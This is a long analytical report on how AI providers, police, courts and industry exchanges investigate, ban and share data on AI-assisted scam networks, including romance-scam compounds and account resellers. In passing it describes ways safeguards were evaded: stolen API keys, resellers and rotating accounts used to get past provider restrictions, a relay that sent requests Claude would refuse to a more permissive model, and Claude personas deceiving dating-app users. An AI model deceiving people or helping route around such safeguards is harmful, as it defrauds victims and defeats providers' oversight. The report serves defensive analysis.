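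Victims who sue often have only a name, IP address, street address or phone number to go on. OpenAI (2026) warns in its guidance on civil cases that it may be unable to find an account from such details alone.

Governments are asking for far more data than they did two years ago, though from a very low start.

| Provider and period | Requests for account details | Requests for prompts or replies | Emergency requests |
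|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43 produced data) | 13 (10 produced data) | 1 (1 produced data) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146 produced data) | 75 (62 produced data) | 10 (1 produced data) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7 produced data) | 2 (2 produced data) | 0 |

OpenAI received a total of 71 requests in the second half of 2024 and 309 a year later. The figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* add up to 794 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data. These counts cover all kinds of crime, yet they look small next to the 22,364 complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025. Even if every request had concerned fraud, police would have asked these companies about only a small part of it, unless each request covered many victims.

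Providers may soon know more about who their customers are. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that since July 2026 Anthropic has been able to require some users to submit government identity documents and a selfie. That would make it harder to use an invented name. It would be less effective against operators who make their workers open the accounts, and the evidence could then identify a trafficked worker by name.

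### Starting from a known prompt

When police have no account to ask about but know exactly what someone typed into a chatbot, they can ask the provider who typed it.

The first known federal warrant of this kind concerned child abuse websites. A man who ran several of them mentioned using ChatGPT while chatting online with an undercover agent, and he quoted some prompts and replies. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* notes that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes. Investigators used the quoted text to get a warrant for the matching account from a court in Maine, and OpenAI gave them a spreadsheet. They later arrested a suspect, but the spreadsheet's contents were not public, so it is unclear how much it helped.

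Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited, because long and specific replies would almost certainly match just one account. Future warrants are the concern, because police have used similar "reverse" warrants to get Google's records of everyone who searched for an address or carried a phone past a crime scene. The location requests are known as geofence warrants, and after Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

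The Supreme Court has since ruled on a geofence warrant, in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the court decided on 29 June 2026 that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location from Google, so they need a valid warrant. The court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was specific enough. It is also unsettled whether requests that start from a prompt are specific enough.

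Scam victims are well placed to supply what such a request needs, since their phones may hold weeks of messages that a model wrote. But OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and police can't do that if all they have is a stock greeting.

### Naming people in court

A company can sue people without knowing who they are. In November 2025, Google sued 25 "John Does" over Lighthouse, the phishing kit mentioned earlier, to unmask and disrupt them, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Disruption can begin before the defendants are named. In another Google case, over a network of hijacked devices called BadBox 2.0, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Preliminary Injunction Order* against defendants identified only as "Does 1–25".

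Google's June 2026 lawsuit is closer to a case of AI-assisted fraud. It concerns Outsider, a phishing kit that rents for as little as $88 a week and can turn AI-written code for an ordinary website into a page that steals passwords and card numbers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, the evidence includes screenshots from the operation's tutorial videos, in which scammers ask Gemini for the code for "gift redemption" pages and then load it into the kit.

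The FBI seized some of the domains, and Shopify storefronts and accounts that the group used for testing. It told reporters that criminals had used the service to steal at least 3.87 million cards since July 2023, with associated losses of about $1.9 billion. Yet *Google подав до суду на китайську кіберзлочинну організацію* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Google does not know the defendants' real identities.

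The videos are good evidence that the sellers encouraged customers to use Gemini, but they don't show who the sellers are. Google runs the model, so in principle it could search its logs for the exact prompts shown on the screen, much as OpenAI did for the investigators in Maine. If it did, it didn't find a name to put in the complaint.

Google has named defendants when it had more evidence of who they were. In a 2024 suit over fake investment apps, which did not involve AI, Google named two developers, listed their aliases and said where it believed they lived, according to OffshoreAlert's *Google LLC v. Yunfeng Sun et al*. The two had allegedly distributed apps through Google's own store, which requires a developer account, so they probably left more identifying evidence than a text message would have.

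Microsoft got further in a case about AI misuse rather than fraud. A group it calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to reach Microsoft's AI image service, got around its safety limits and resold the access. Microsoft had noticed the stolen keys in use on its service, so provider records played a part. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people. After a court let it seize a website the group relied on, members began to speculate about one another's identities, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure and the members' reactions to it seem to have been at least as useful as the logs.

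Cases against the owners of scam compounds have relied on older kinds of evidence than chatbot logs, which usually lead to the person who was typing. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering through compounds that used forced labour. The American and British governments also imposed sanctions on him. Prosecutors said he had kept records of the compounds, including their profits from scams. Such records tie the money to the person in charge.

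A raid can produce evidence that no provider has. In April 2026, Thailand's military took reporters through O'Smach, a compound on the Cambodian border where some 10,000 people had worked. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) puts its area at about 197 acres. Journalists also read scam scripts. If investigators found the wording of such a script in a provider's logs, they could connect an account to a building, but they would still have to show who gave the orders there.

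### Poipet: a city but no names

A provider can learn a lot about a scam network without identifying its operator, as OpenAI did with the network it banned after WhatsApp's tip and reported in July 2026. The network's users ran several kinds of scam and often combined them. Some posed as romantic partners and then recommended cryptocurrency or gold trading, and others offered gambling bonuses that were about to expire. They used ChatGPT to forge passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and gambling screens. They also told victims to keep the conversations secret and to send screenshots of their transfers as proof.

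OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not check this and does not know the total.

OpenAI did not publish its full reasons for placing the network in or around Poipet. Users had made advertisements for jobs in the city, which is an obvious clue. Poipet also fits the type of crime, since The Record describes it as having deep ties to scam operations run by Chinese gangs. This is fairly weak evidence, because it would apply equally to any scam group in the city.

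The company did not name a person, a business or a building. The office records it found concerned the workers, so they would probably identify the staff before an owner. The screenshots of transfers might be more useful for finding the operator. If workers uploaded any, the images could show the account that received the money, and a bank or exchange could then say who had opened it.

Local police would normally do the next part of the work, but their record in Cambodia is poor. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* assesses the government's crackdown on scam compounds, which ran from July 2025 to the end of April 2026. AsiaNews (2026) reports that at the height of the crackdown, the gambling regulator approved licences for 16 casinos directly linked to known scam centres, including one in Poipet. OpenAI does not connect the network it describes to that casino or any other.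 But a provider that sends evidence to the local authorities can't assume they will use it.

### Why the person typing may be a victim

The job advertisements, staff debts and talk of escape in the Poipet accounts fit the way debt bondage usually works in the region. A recruit accepts what looks like an office job, then finds that he owes the company for his journey and can't leave until he has paid. Some of the Poipet users discussed whether people who had been trafficked and forced to scam could face criminal charges.

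Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan man, described such work in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025). He said he searched property websites for American estate agents and approached dozens of them a week while posing as a wealthy investor. Reuters could not verify every detail, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from scam compounds, and his story matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers whom Reuters had interviewed.

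A provider's log of that work would show someone lying to strangers for money day after day, but it might not show that the person was being held captive. Investigators who stopped at the account would have mistaken a witness for the culprit.

Not everybody in a compound is a captive, and OpenAI says it can't determine the circumstances of any one user in the Poipet network. An account's content still gives some evidence of the user's role. Someone who translates chats all day is more likely to be a worker, while someone who sets fines and hires staff is more likely to hold power over others. Even a supervisor may have started as a captive.

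### What a ban requires, and what a conviction requires

A company can close an account on much weaker evidence than a court needs to imprison someone.

| Decision | What it takes in the United States | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The company concludes that the user broke its rules | The company |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, and a specific description of what police will search and seize | A judge |
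| Civil judgment | The claim is more likely true than not, in most cases | A judge or jury |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A judge or jury |

The warrant standard comes from the Fourth Amendment, which is quoted in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026). Sanctions don't fit neatly into the table because a government can impose them without a trial.

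OpenAI's bans were justified whether or not it was right about Poipet, because forging passports and deceiving investors break its rules anywhere. A prosecutor, however, would have to prove that a particular defendant used the account or directed those who did, and that he knew the scheme was fraudulent. Logs can help, but the defendant can claim that someone stole the account or that several people shared it. To rebut this, the prosecutor would want other evidence, such as a seized phone, a payment in the defendant's name or a colleague's testimony.

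The lower standard for bans makes sense, because a company that waited for courtroom proof would let scammers keep operating for months. It also means companies will close some innocent people's accounts. For example, a translator may handle suspicious messages for a client, or an honest customer may share a reseller's connection with a gang.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all reasons and not just fraud. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. The much larger wave of bans may have caught more innocent people, or reviewers may have become more generous.

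The reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in 2026, but this is not the error rate, because most banned users never appealed. If they were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. The real number is probably well below that, because an honest customer who has lost years of work has more reason to appeal than a scammer who has lost one of hundreds of throwaway accounts. The figures also don't show how many successful appeals came from scammers with a convincing story.

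Wrongly naming someone as the operator is harder to undo than wrongly banning a chatbot account, which an appeal can restore fairly easily. If an operator registers with a stolen passport, the provider's records will point to the passport's owner, and so will a payment account opened with the same document. Two records that seem to confirm each other may therefore both depend on one stolen passport, and its owner may not find out until the police arrive.

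## What happens after the accounts are banned?

When a fraud group's accounts are banned, it loses only those logins and the conversations stored under them. It keeps its staff, scripts, fake websites, wallets and victims' phone numbers. A new account costs little or nothing, and several companies offer models that write well enough to deceive people.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with some changes to their behaviour. Some scammers had begun asking ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups run by one gang, probably in Cambodia, the gang tried to reassure its victims by generating messages that claimed a competitor had falsely reported the groups. An OpenAI investigator received one of these messages on WhatsApp, so the gang could evidently still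 reach people there.

### Where banned operators go

Displacement is a banned operator's move to another account, model or method. Where the operator goes determines how much work the move takes and who can see it.

| Where the operator goes | What the operator has to replace | What the provider that imposed the ban can see |
|---|---|---|
| A new account with the same provider | Login, and perhaps payment method and connection | The new activity, if it recognises the operator |
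| Another company's model | The same, plus any software built around the old model | Nothing, unless the other company shares its findings |
| An open-weight model run privately | The model itself, plus suitable machines and someone to run them | Nothing, and no other provider has logs either |

The best-described case of an operation returning to the same provider involves propaganda. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI banned a new set of accounts that were writing for the same fake outlets. The users, who apparently worked for a marketing company, also wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. They made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and apparently used other companies' tools to make videos. VIGINUM, a French government agency, had independently noticed that the operation's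 use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Exposure seems to have changed the operators' methods without stopping them.

OpenAI has also linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It could make the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed account. The operators may have moved from one provider to the other, or they may have had accounts with both all along. A group that already uses several models can respond to a ban by giving more work to the models it still has.

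A move to an open-weight model is the hardest to study, and nobody knows how many groups have made one. If a banned scammer downloads a model and runs it privately, the provider sees the old accounts go quiet, just as it would if the scammer had quit. Running a model takes some skill and equipment, and most of the workers in Gressel and colleagues' study just copied and pasted into a chatbot. But romance scams don't need the best model, so a group that kept losing its accounts would have a workable alternative.

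### The dating-app network

The studio behind the dating apps described earlier had several ways to keep going if it lost an account. Anthropic calls the studio GTG-15001. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for groups it finds misusing AI. The studio was based in China and aimed its 20-odd apps, including ROMI, LUMA and GRACECHAT, at Americans, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026).

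Claude's personas followed a fixed sequence of conversation stages. The studio's software also generated fake "likes" and profile visitors, and played recorded video when no real person was available to appear.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, gig workers who joined by invitation. They earned money for each message, video call and social media follow, and could cash out once they reached a low threshold. Another company's model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. The worker's choice overrode any reply Claude was preparing at the same time, which suggests that Claude could sometimes reply even from a real person's profile.

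Claude sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, an average of about 94 for each of the 25,000 people, or nearly seven a day. The true average may be lower, because 25,000 is a minimum. Each of the 4,700 personas sent roughly 500 messages on average, and the whole network sent about two every second, day and night. To match this, the studio would have needed more than 230 people working every day, each sending one message a minute through a 12-hour shift.

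The average probably includes both people who left after a greeting and people who talked for hours, but Anthropic did not publish the spread. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, notes that Anthropic also left out the users' ages and sexes, how much money they lost and the name of the studio.

No single exchange revealed the fraud because most of what made it a fraud happened outside the chat. The service had advertised real people, and a gig worker on a video call might already have convinced a user that the other profiles were real too. Reading more transcripts would have shown that the service was large, but not what it had advertised.

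The studio got around Anthropic's refusal to sell to customers in China by obtaining access through Chinese resellers and repeatedly switching accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it could attribute to the studio. It told Apple and Google how the apps had passed their reviews, but did not report whether the apps then closed or continued with a different model. Other companies' models handled the workers' replies and the profile pictures, so the studio could have replaced Claude without changing those models.

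### The market for resold access

A reseller, or relay, passes its customers' requests to a model through accounts that the reseller controls. Some do this openly, such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one service and reports 10 million users. Others hide their customers from the provider, and often hide that they are reselling.

In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how both criminals and state-backed hackers use this hidden market. Besides relay tools that pool accounts, they can get ready-made software that opens new accounts automatically. Some pooled accounts are free trials, so the providers pay for part of the misuse. The pooling software is often legal and has legitimate uses, such as letting a business manage its subscriptions to several models in one place.

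The best-documented part of the market is in China, where demand is high because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services. Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found access to Claude on sale for about a tenth of the official price. Separate businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and find the customers. When a provider closes an account, the other businesses are unaffected, and a new relay appears within hours.

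One operator told China News Weekly that starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), according to 凤凰网's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* describes sellers who share a single subscription among 20 customers. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

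Most customers of unofficial resellers, or relays, are probably not fraudsters. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, many by researchers in places where the providers don't sell. A provider that closes a relay may therefore disrupt academic research as well as fraud. Investigators who want a relay's customer records may also have nobody to ask, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

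However, Anthropic found that some relays save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies as training data. In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about similar sales. A relay might hold the conversation that links a scam to a paying customer, but to hand it over, the relay would have to admit what it does.

Police can disrupt a reseller more than an account ban can. In May, a relay operator in Shanghai announced that he was closing his service after spending 37 days in detention for obtaining model access illegally. He was out on bail and expected to be convicted. Another operator told China News Weekly that some competitors hurriedly shut down when they heard the news. This is only one operator's description, and it doesn't show whether the competitors' customers bought access elsewhere.

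### When the reseller changes the model

Someone who buys "Claude" from a reseller may get a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check designed to recognise the advertised model from its answers.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers asked each relay factual questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave noticeably different results from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers retested 35 relay-model combinations after 11 to 18 days, and seven had changed from matching the official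 service to differing from it, or the reverse.

These tests show that the relay controls what the customer gets, though they can't show which model answered, and a relay can also change the results by altering a customer's instructions. If a provider bans some of a relay's accounts, the relay can send the same requests through other accounts or to another company's model. A scammer who uses the relay could therefore switch providers without noticing.

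Anthropic found a platform that had automated part of this process. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Its developer added software that identified requests Claude would probably refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. A seller of scam software could offer the same feature.

### What a provider can still see

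An account that belongs to one person gives investigators a fairly clear record of what that person did. A pool of accounts breaks the link between account and user, because many people may send requests through one account and one person's requests may be spread across many accounts.

Suppose a student, a novelist and a romance-scam gang all use a relay that sends each request to whichever of its 50 accounts is free. Every account's log then contains a mix of essays, fiction and scam messages. If the provider notices the scam messages in one account and bans it, all three users lose about 2% of their capacity. The account's billing details lead to the relay rather than the gang.

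Relays can mix customers together without meaning to hide anyone. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five freely available programs for running a relay and found that none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. A large relay may not be able to separate all its customers anyway. Anthropic allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with one organisation and more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

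Pooling also makes each account's traffic volume a poor clue. The 5,380 accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to relay its customers' requests each handled fewer than six requests a day on average, which is less than many office workers send in a morning.

Accounts in a pool often share other traits, which help providers find the whole pool. Google recommends analysing network data associated with known relay services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signals the company used to trace three Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities. These included IP addresses, shared payment methods, and technical details sent with each request. Some accounts also worked in step, as if software were dividing one workload among them. In one case, the technical details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had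 seen the same groups on their services also helped Anthropic.

These signals are better at identifying the relay than the customer behind it. One network Anthropic found managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. To find a gang inside such a network, investigators need a detail that recurs across the gang's accounts, such as a fake company name or the instructions for its chatbot. For GTG-15001, one such clue was the proxy server that carried its requests.

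Providers temporarily store parts of recent prompts to save computation, and customers who share a credential can sometimes find out whether another customer has sent a particular text. To protect privacy, Sun and colleagues propose that relays attach a label to each request, derived from the customer's identity, which the provider would use to keep customers apart. The same label could let a provider see that all the love letters came from one customer, without learning the customer's name. An honest relay could adopt this with little effort, but one that sells to criminals has good reason not to, unless providers start requiring more of intermediaries.

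### Alibaba's second pool

The clearest reported case of operators switching accounts after a ban comes from outside consumer fraud. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used two main pools of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's Qwen models on them. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to the second.

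Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, an average of about 850 each. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently using the same suppliers. Few scam gangs have a budget close to Alibaba's, but they can rent access from the same kind of network and share its spare accounts with other customers.

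Banning thousands of accounts did not end Alibaba's activity in this case. It's unclear how much the ban slowed it, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the interruption lasted or what the daily traffic was before and after.

Anthropic says it tries to attribute relay accounts to an organisation and then act against everything linked to it, rather than ban the accounts one at a time. If an operator has 5,000 accounts and the provider closes 50 a day, the operator can replace them as they go and may work out from the losses what the provider is looking for, whereas closing them all together leaves a sudden gap to fill. Attribution can also uncover accounts that look harmless alone, such as GTG-15001 employees' own accounts, and makes it easier to recognise the group when it comes back.

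The drawback of waiting is that the activity continues while investigators gather evidence. At GTG-15001's rate, each extra day meant about 170,000 more messages from personas to people who thought the personas were real. Anthropic explains this policy in the context of companies that copy its models, where waiting mainly lets them collect more of Claude's answers. In a romance scam, a victim could lose their savings within a few days. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger in fraud, even if it means closing fewer accounts. Anthropic doesn't always wait, and it says its general account-abuse systems often catch accounts linked to Chinese relay networks.

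Even a broad ban may not last. When Anthropic investigated the virologists' platform in May 2026, it banned every account it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developer was using ordinary subscriptions opened under new identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic still recognised the operator, but without the earlier investigation, the new subscriptions might have looked like those of unrelated customers.

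### How to tell whether a ban worked

A successful ban should keep the operator away for longer, make new accounts more expensive, or reduce the number of victims. Providers publish very little about any of these outcomes.

| Measure | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to return | "Within days" for the virologists' platform; "quickly" for Alibaba | Regular figures for fraud groups |
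| Cost per account | Resale prices and the cost of starting a relay, from journalists and researchers | What operators pay for each account, and how long it lasts |
| Victims reached | Estimates for a few campaigns before the ban | Any count for the same campaigns afterwards |

The time banned operators take to return can mislead, because a provider can time only the returns it notices. Suppose it bans ten operators and later recognises four of them, after 3, 5, 8 and 30 days. The average is 11.5 days. The other six may have given up, moved to another company or come back unnoticed. If the provider had also missed the two fastest, the average would have been 19 days, so worse detection would have made its bans look more effective. A useful figure would have to include how many operators the provider never saw again and how long it had been looking.

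The cost of accounts matters only in relation to what the scam earns. A rough formula is:

daily cost of accounts = number in use × price of each ÷ days each one lasts

At an invented price of $5 per account, a gang using 100 accounts that each last ten days spends $50 a day replacing them. If the provider closes each account after one day instead, the gang spends $500 a day. A gang with an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI thought possible for "Date Bait", could afford that. This calculation leaves out lost time and interrupted conversations, which may hurt a romance scam more than the cost of replacing accounts.

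Resale prices are an indirect measure of whether bans are making accounts scarce. If they were, the price of access to Claude through a reseller should rise towards the official price. The reported discount of about 90% suggests that this hasn't happened, at least in China. But the discount is hard to interpret, because 华尔街见闻 attributes falling profits to a price war between resellers, and a very cheap "Claude" may actually be a different model.

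The number of victims matters most, but the provider can no longer observe them once it bans the accounts. Anthropic could count GTG-15001's targets from its own logs, and OpenAI could estimate the Poipet network's from the scammers' messages, but only for the period before the bans. To find out whether fewer people were cheated afterwards, someone would have to track the same fake profiles, apps or payment accounts through services that still have data on them. For example, an app store could check whether the dating apps were still gaining users, and a bank could check whether victims were still paying the same recipients.

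Companies publish how many accounts or networks they have banned. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Anthropic counts its banned accounts in the millions. These totals measure effort, and they can go up when bans fail to stop a gang. A gang that quits after losing 100 accounts adds 100 to the total, while one that replaces them every ten days and loses them all each time adds about 3,650 in a year.

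## Why is it hard for companies to share what they know?

A company that bans a scam group can warn other AI providers and the platforms where the group looks for victims. Some companies do this, and a few of the results are public. But almost all sharing is voluntary, and a cautious company can usually find a legal, commercial or technical reason to keep most of what it knows to itself.

### What OpenAI and Meta found together

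In 2024, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write and translate short messages in Japanese, Chinese and English. Some messages were public comments for Facebook, X and Instagram, often about golf, addressed to men who seemed to be over 40, many of whom worked in medicine. Most were parts of private conversations in which the senders, posing as women, soon suggested moving to a more secure messaging app, grew affectionate, and then boasted about money they had made in currencies, cryptocurrency or gold.

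OpenAI had the fake biographies, the sequence of steps and mentions of payments worth thousands of dollars. It could not see how the scammers delivered the private messages or whether anyone had paid. It shared its findings with other companies, and Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) confirms that they prompted Meta's investigation. Meta disrupted related activity on its own services. That activity appeared to come from a newly opened scam compound in Cambodia.

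OpenAI's February 2025 report on the case repeats Meta's finding about the compound. Meta started from OpenAI's leads and OpenAI then cited Meta, so the two companies' agreement on Cambodia is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither company says how many accounts Meta removed in this case. Meta's figure of more than two million covers all the scam centres it acted against that year.

Meta also alerted OpenAI to the fake-job scheme, described earlier, that translated between Urdu and English. Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, alerted OpenAI to the Poipet network.

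Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) made the second joint case public in August. The details of the case match "Wrong Number", the TikTok-likes scam. OpenAI had the opening text message and the translated chats, and WhatsApp had the accounts that victims contacted next, but neither company could follow the scam to Telegram or to the cryptocurrency deposits. Meta says scammers move people between services so that each company sees only part of the scam.

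By working together, the companies linked the fake likes to a scam centre in Cambodia that was also running a scooter-rental pyramid scheme and offering cryptocurrency investments. In its own report, OpenAI had described a Cambodian origin only as "likely". Meta did not publish what each company contributed or how many accounts they closed. In the same announcement, Meta reported that over six months WhatsApp had banned 6.8 million accounts worldwide that were linked to scam centres, but most of those bans were unrelated to this case.

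Much larger exchanges have followed. In May 2026, American agencies spent four days in Washington with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Coinbase. The agencies described specific targets in Southeast Asia, and the companies combined this information with their own records. According to Security Boulevard's *Meta, Microsoft, DOJ, and Others Disrupt Southeast Asia Scam Compounds* (2026), the operation disrupted 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, and Thai police arrested 63 people and closed nine compounds. The companies and agencies also froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. That is about 0.05 per cent of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, though closing a compound may also prevent losses that the frozen amount doesn't include.

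A company with good records can use a short list of leads to find many fraudulent accounts. Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses through the Global Signal Exchange, a non-profit clearing house for scam data. Google searched its own systems for connections to them and found nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 cloned bank websites, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026). The exchange published this case to promote itself, so the case is presumably one of its best.

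### Where companies share

| Channel | Who takes part | What it carries | Is fraud in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Any companies whose investigators are in touch | Leads and findings about one case | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | Not as a category |
| Global Signal Exchange | Google, Meta, Microsoft, GovTech Singapore and others | Web, IP and email addresses, and scam reports | Yes |
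| Tech Against Scams Coalition | Meta, Match Group, Coinbase and other cryptocurrency companies | Threat information and joint meetings | Yes |
| Industry accord of March 2026 | 11 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft | A pledge to share through other channels | Yes |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Proposed by a group of over 120 organisations | Reports of AI security incidents and near misses | Not mentioned |

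Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most capable models, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what they may exchange. They could share a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, or details of a group trying to gain unauthorised access. Information about a gang that opens an ordinary account and asks for translations doesn't fit easily into any of the categories. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach teams who could act on it. That is sensible for a new exchange, but it leaves out the most common way scammers use AI.

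The Global Signal Exchange, which collects fraud data, held 320 million signals from 32 providers in July 2025, according to Identity Week, and over a billion by May 2026. A signal may be a single suspicious web address, and several members may report the same one, so the total isn't a count of scams. Members choose who receives their data, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*. This makes joining less risky, but it also means a member can't assume it is searching everything the others have contributed.

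Tech Against Scams began in May 2024 to fight romance and investment scams. Fortune (2024) called the coalition unusual because it joined technology and cryptocurrency companies with the owner of Tinder. Its member Gemini is a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's model of the same name.

OpenAI signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026), which names both the coalition and the Global Signal Exchange as places to share information. Nathaniel Gleicher, who leads Meta's work against fraud, said that companies used to exchange information during particular investigations and would now do it regularly, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026). But the accord commits the companies only to "collective efforts" to share information where the law permits, and sets no minimum, deadline or penalty. The signatories listed in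 Courington's *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (2026) include Levi Strauss but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic do exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, but under rules written for other dangers.

In August 2026, members of an alliance led by the chip company Nvidia published the newest proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a confidential system for learning from failures, such as an AI agent that breaks into something it should not have accessed. A scam chatbot that does what its owner wants is not a failure in that sense, so this proposal also does not target fraud.

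Companies that want to share fraud data have plenty of places to do it. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* compared 12 private exchanges operating in the United States in late 2025 and found that only four worked across several industries. Interviewees told the researchers that some companies join, often for a fee, but then neither contribute data nor answer requests. The researchers don't know how common this is, but they identify legal and regulatory worries as a key barrier.

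### What privacy law allows

A fraud report usually contains information about identifiable people, including victims. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what an online service may disclose voluntarily. If Pfefferkorn is right that the Act covers prompts and replies, a provider may not share the text of a chat, even with another company, unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent or the protection of the provider's own rights or property.

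The rule for account records is surprisingly loose by comparison. A provider may give another company the email or IP address behind an account, but needs an exception or legal papers to give the same details to the police. So it could probably tell Meta who had opened a suspicious account, but would have to be more careful about sharing what that person wrote. In a romance scam, that text is often the only evidence that the account is suspicious.

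The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so a company may share personal details if it needs to for that purpose and the person's own interests don't outweigh the need. But the regulation sets tighter limits on data about criminal offences, which might include a list of suspected scammers. Separate EU rules protect the content of messages on services such as WhatsApp.

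Providers also hold evidence from people trying to avoid fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Those chats must contain many of the scammers' current phone numbers, web addresses and scripts, which would be very useful to a bank or a messaging service. But the users were asking for private advice, and some will have pasted in all the messages from a relationship.

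One way around the problem is to share technical evidence without identifying anyone. While investigating accounts possibly linked to North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses that hosted malicious programs unknown to security companies. It removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the programs. Companies could share the address of a fake trading site in the same way. This is harder to do with the exchange accounts that scammers find hardest to replace, because those accounts are personal data.

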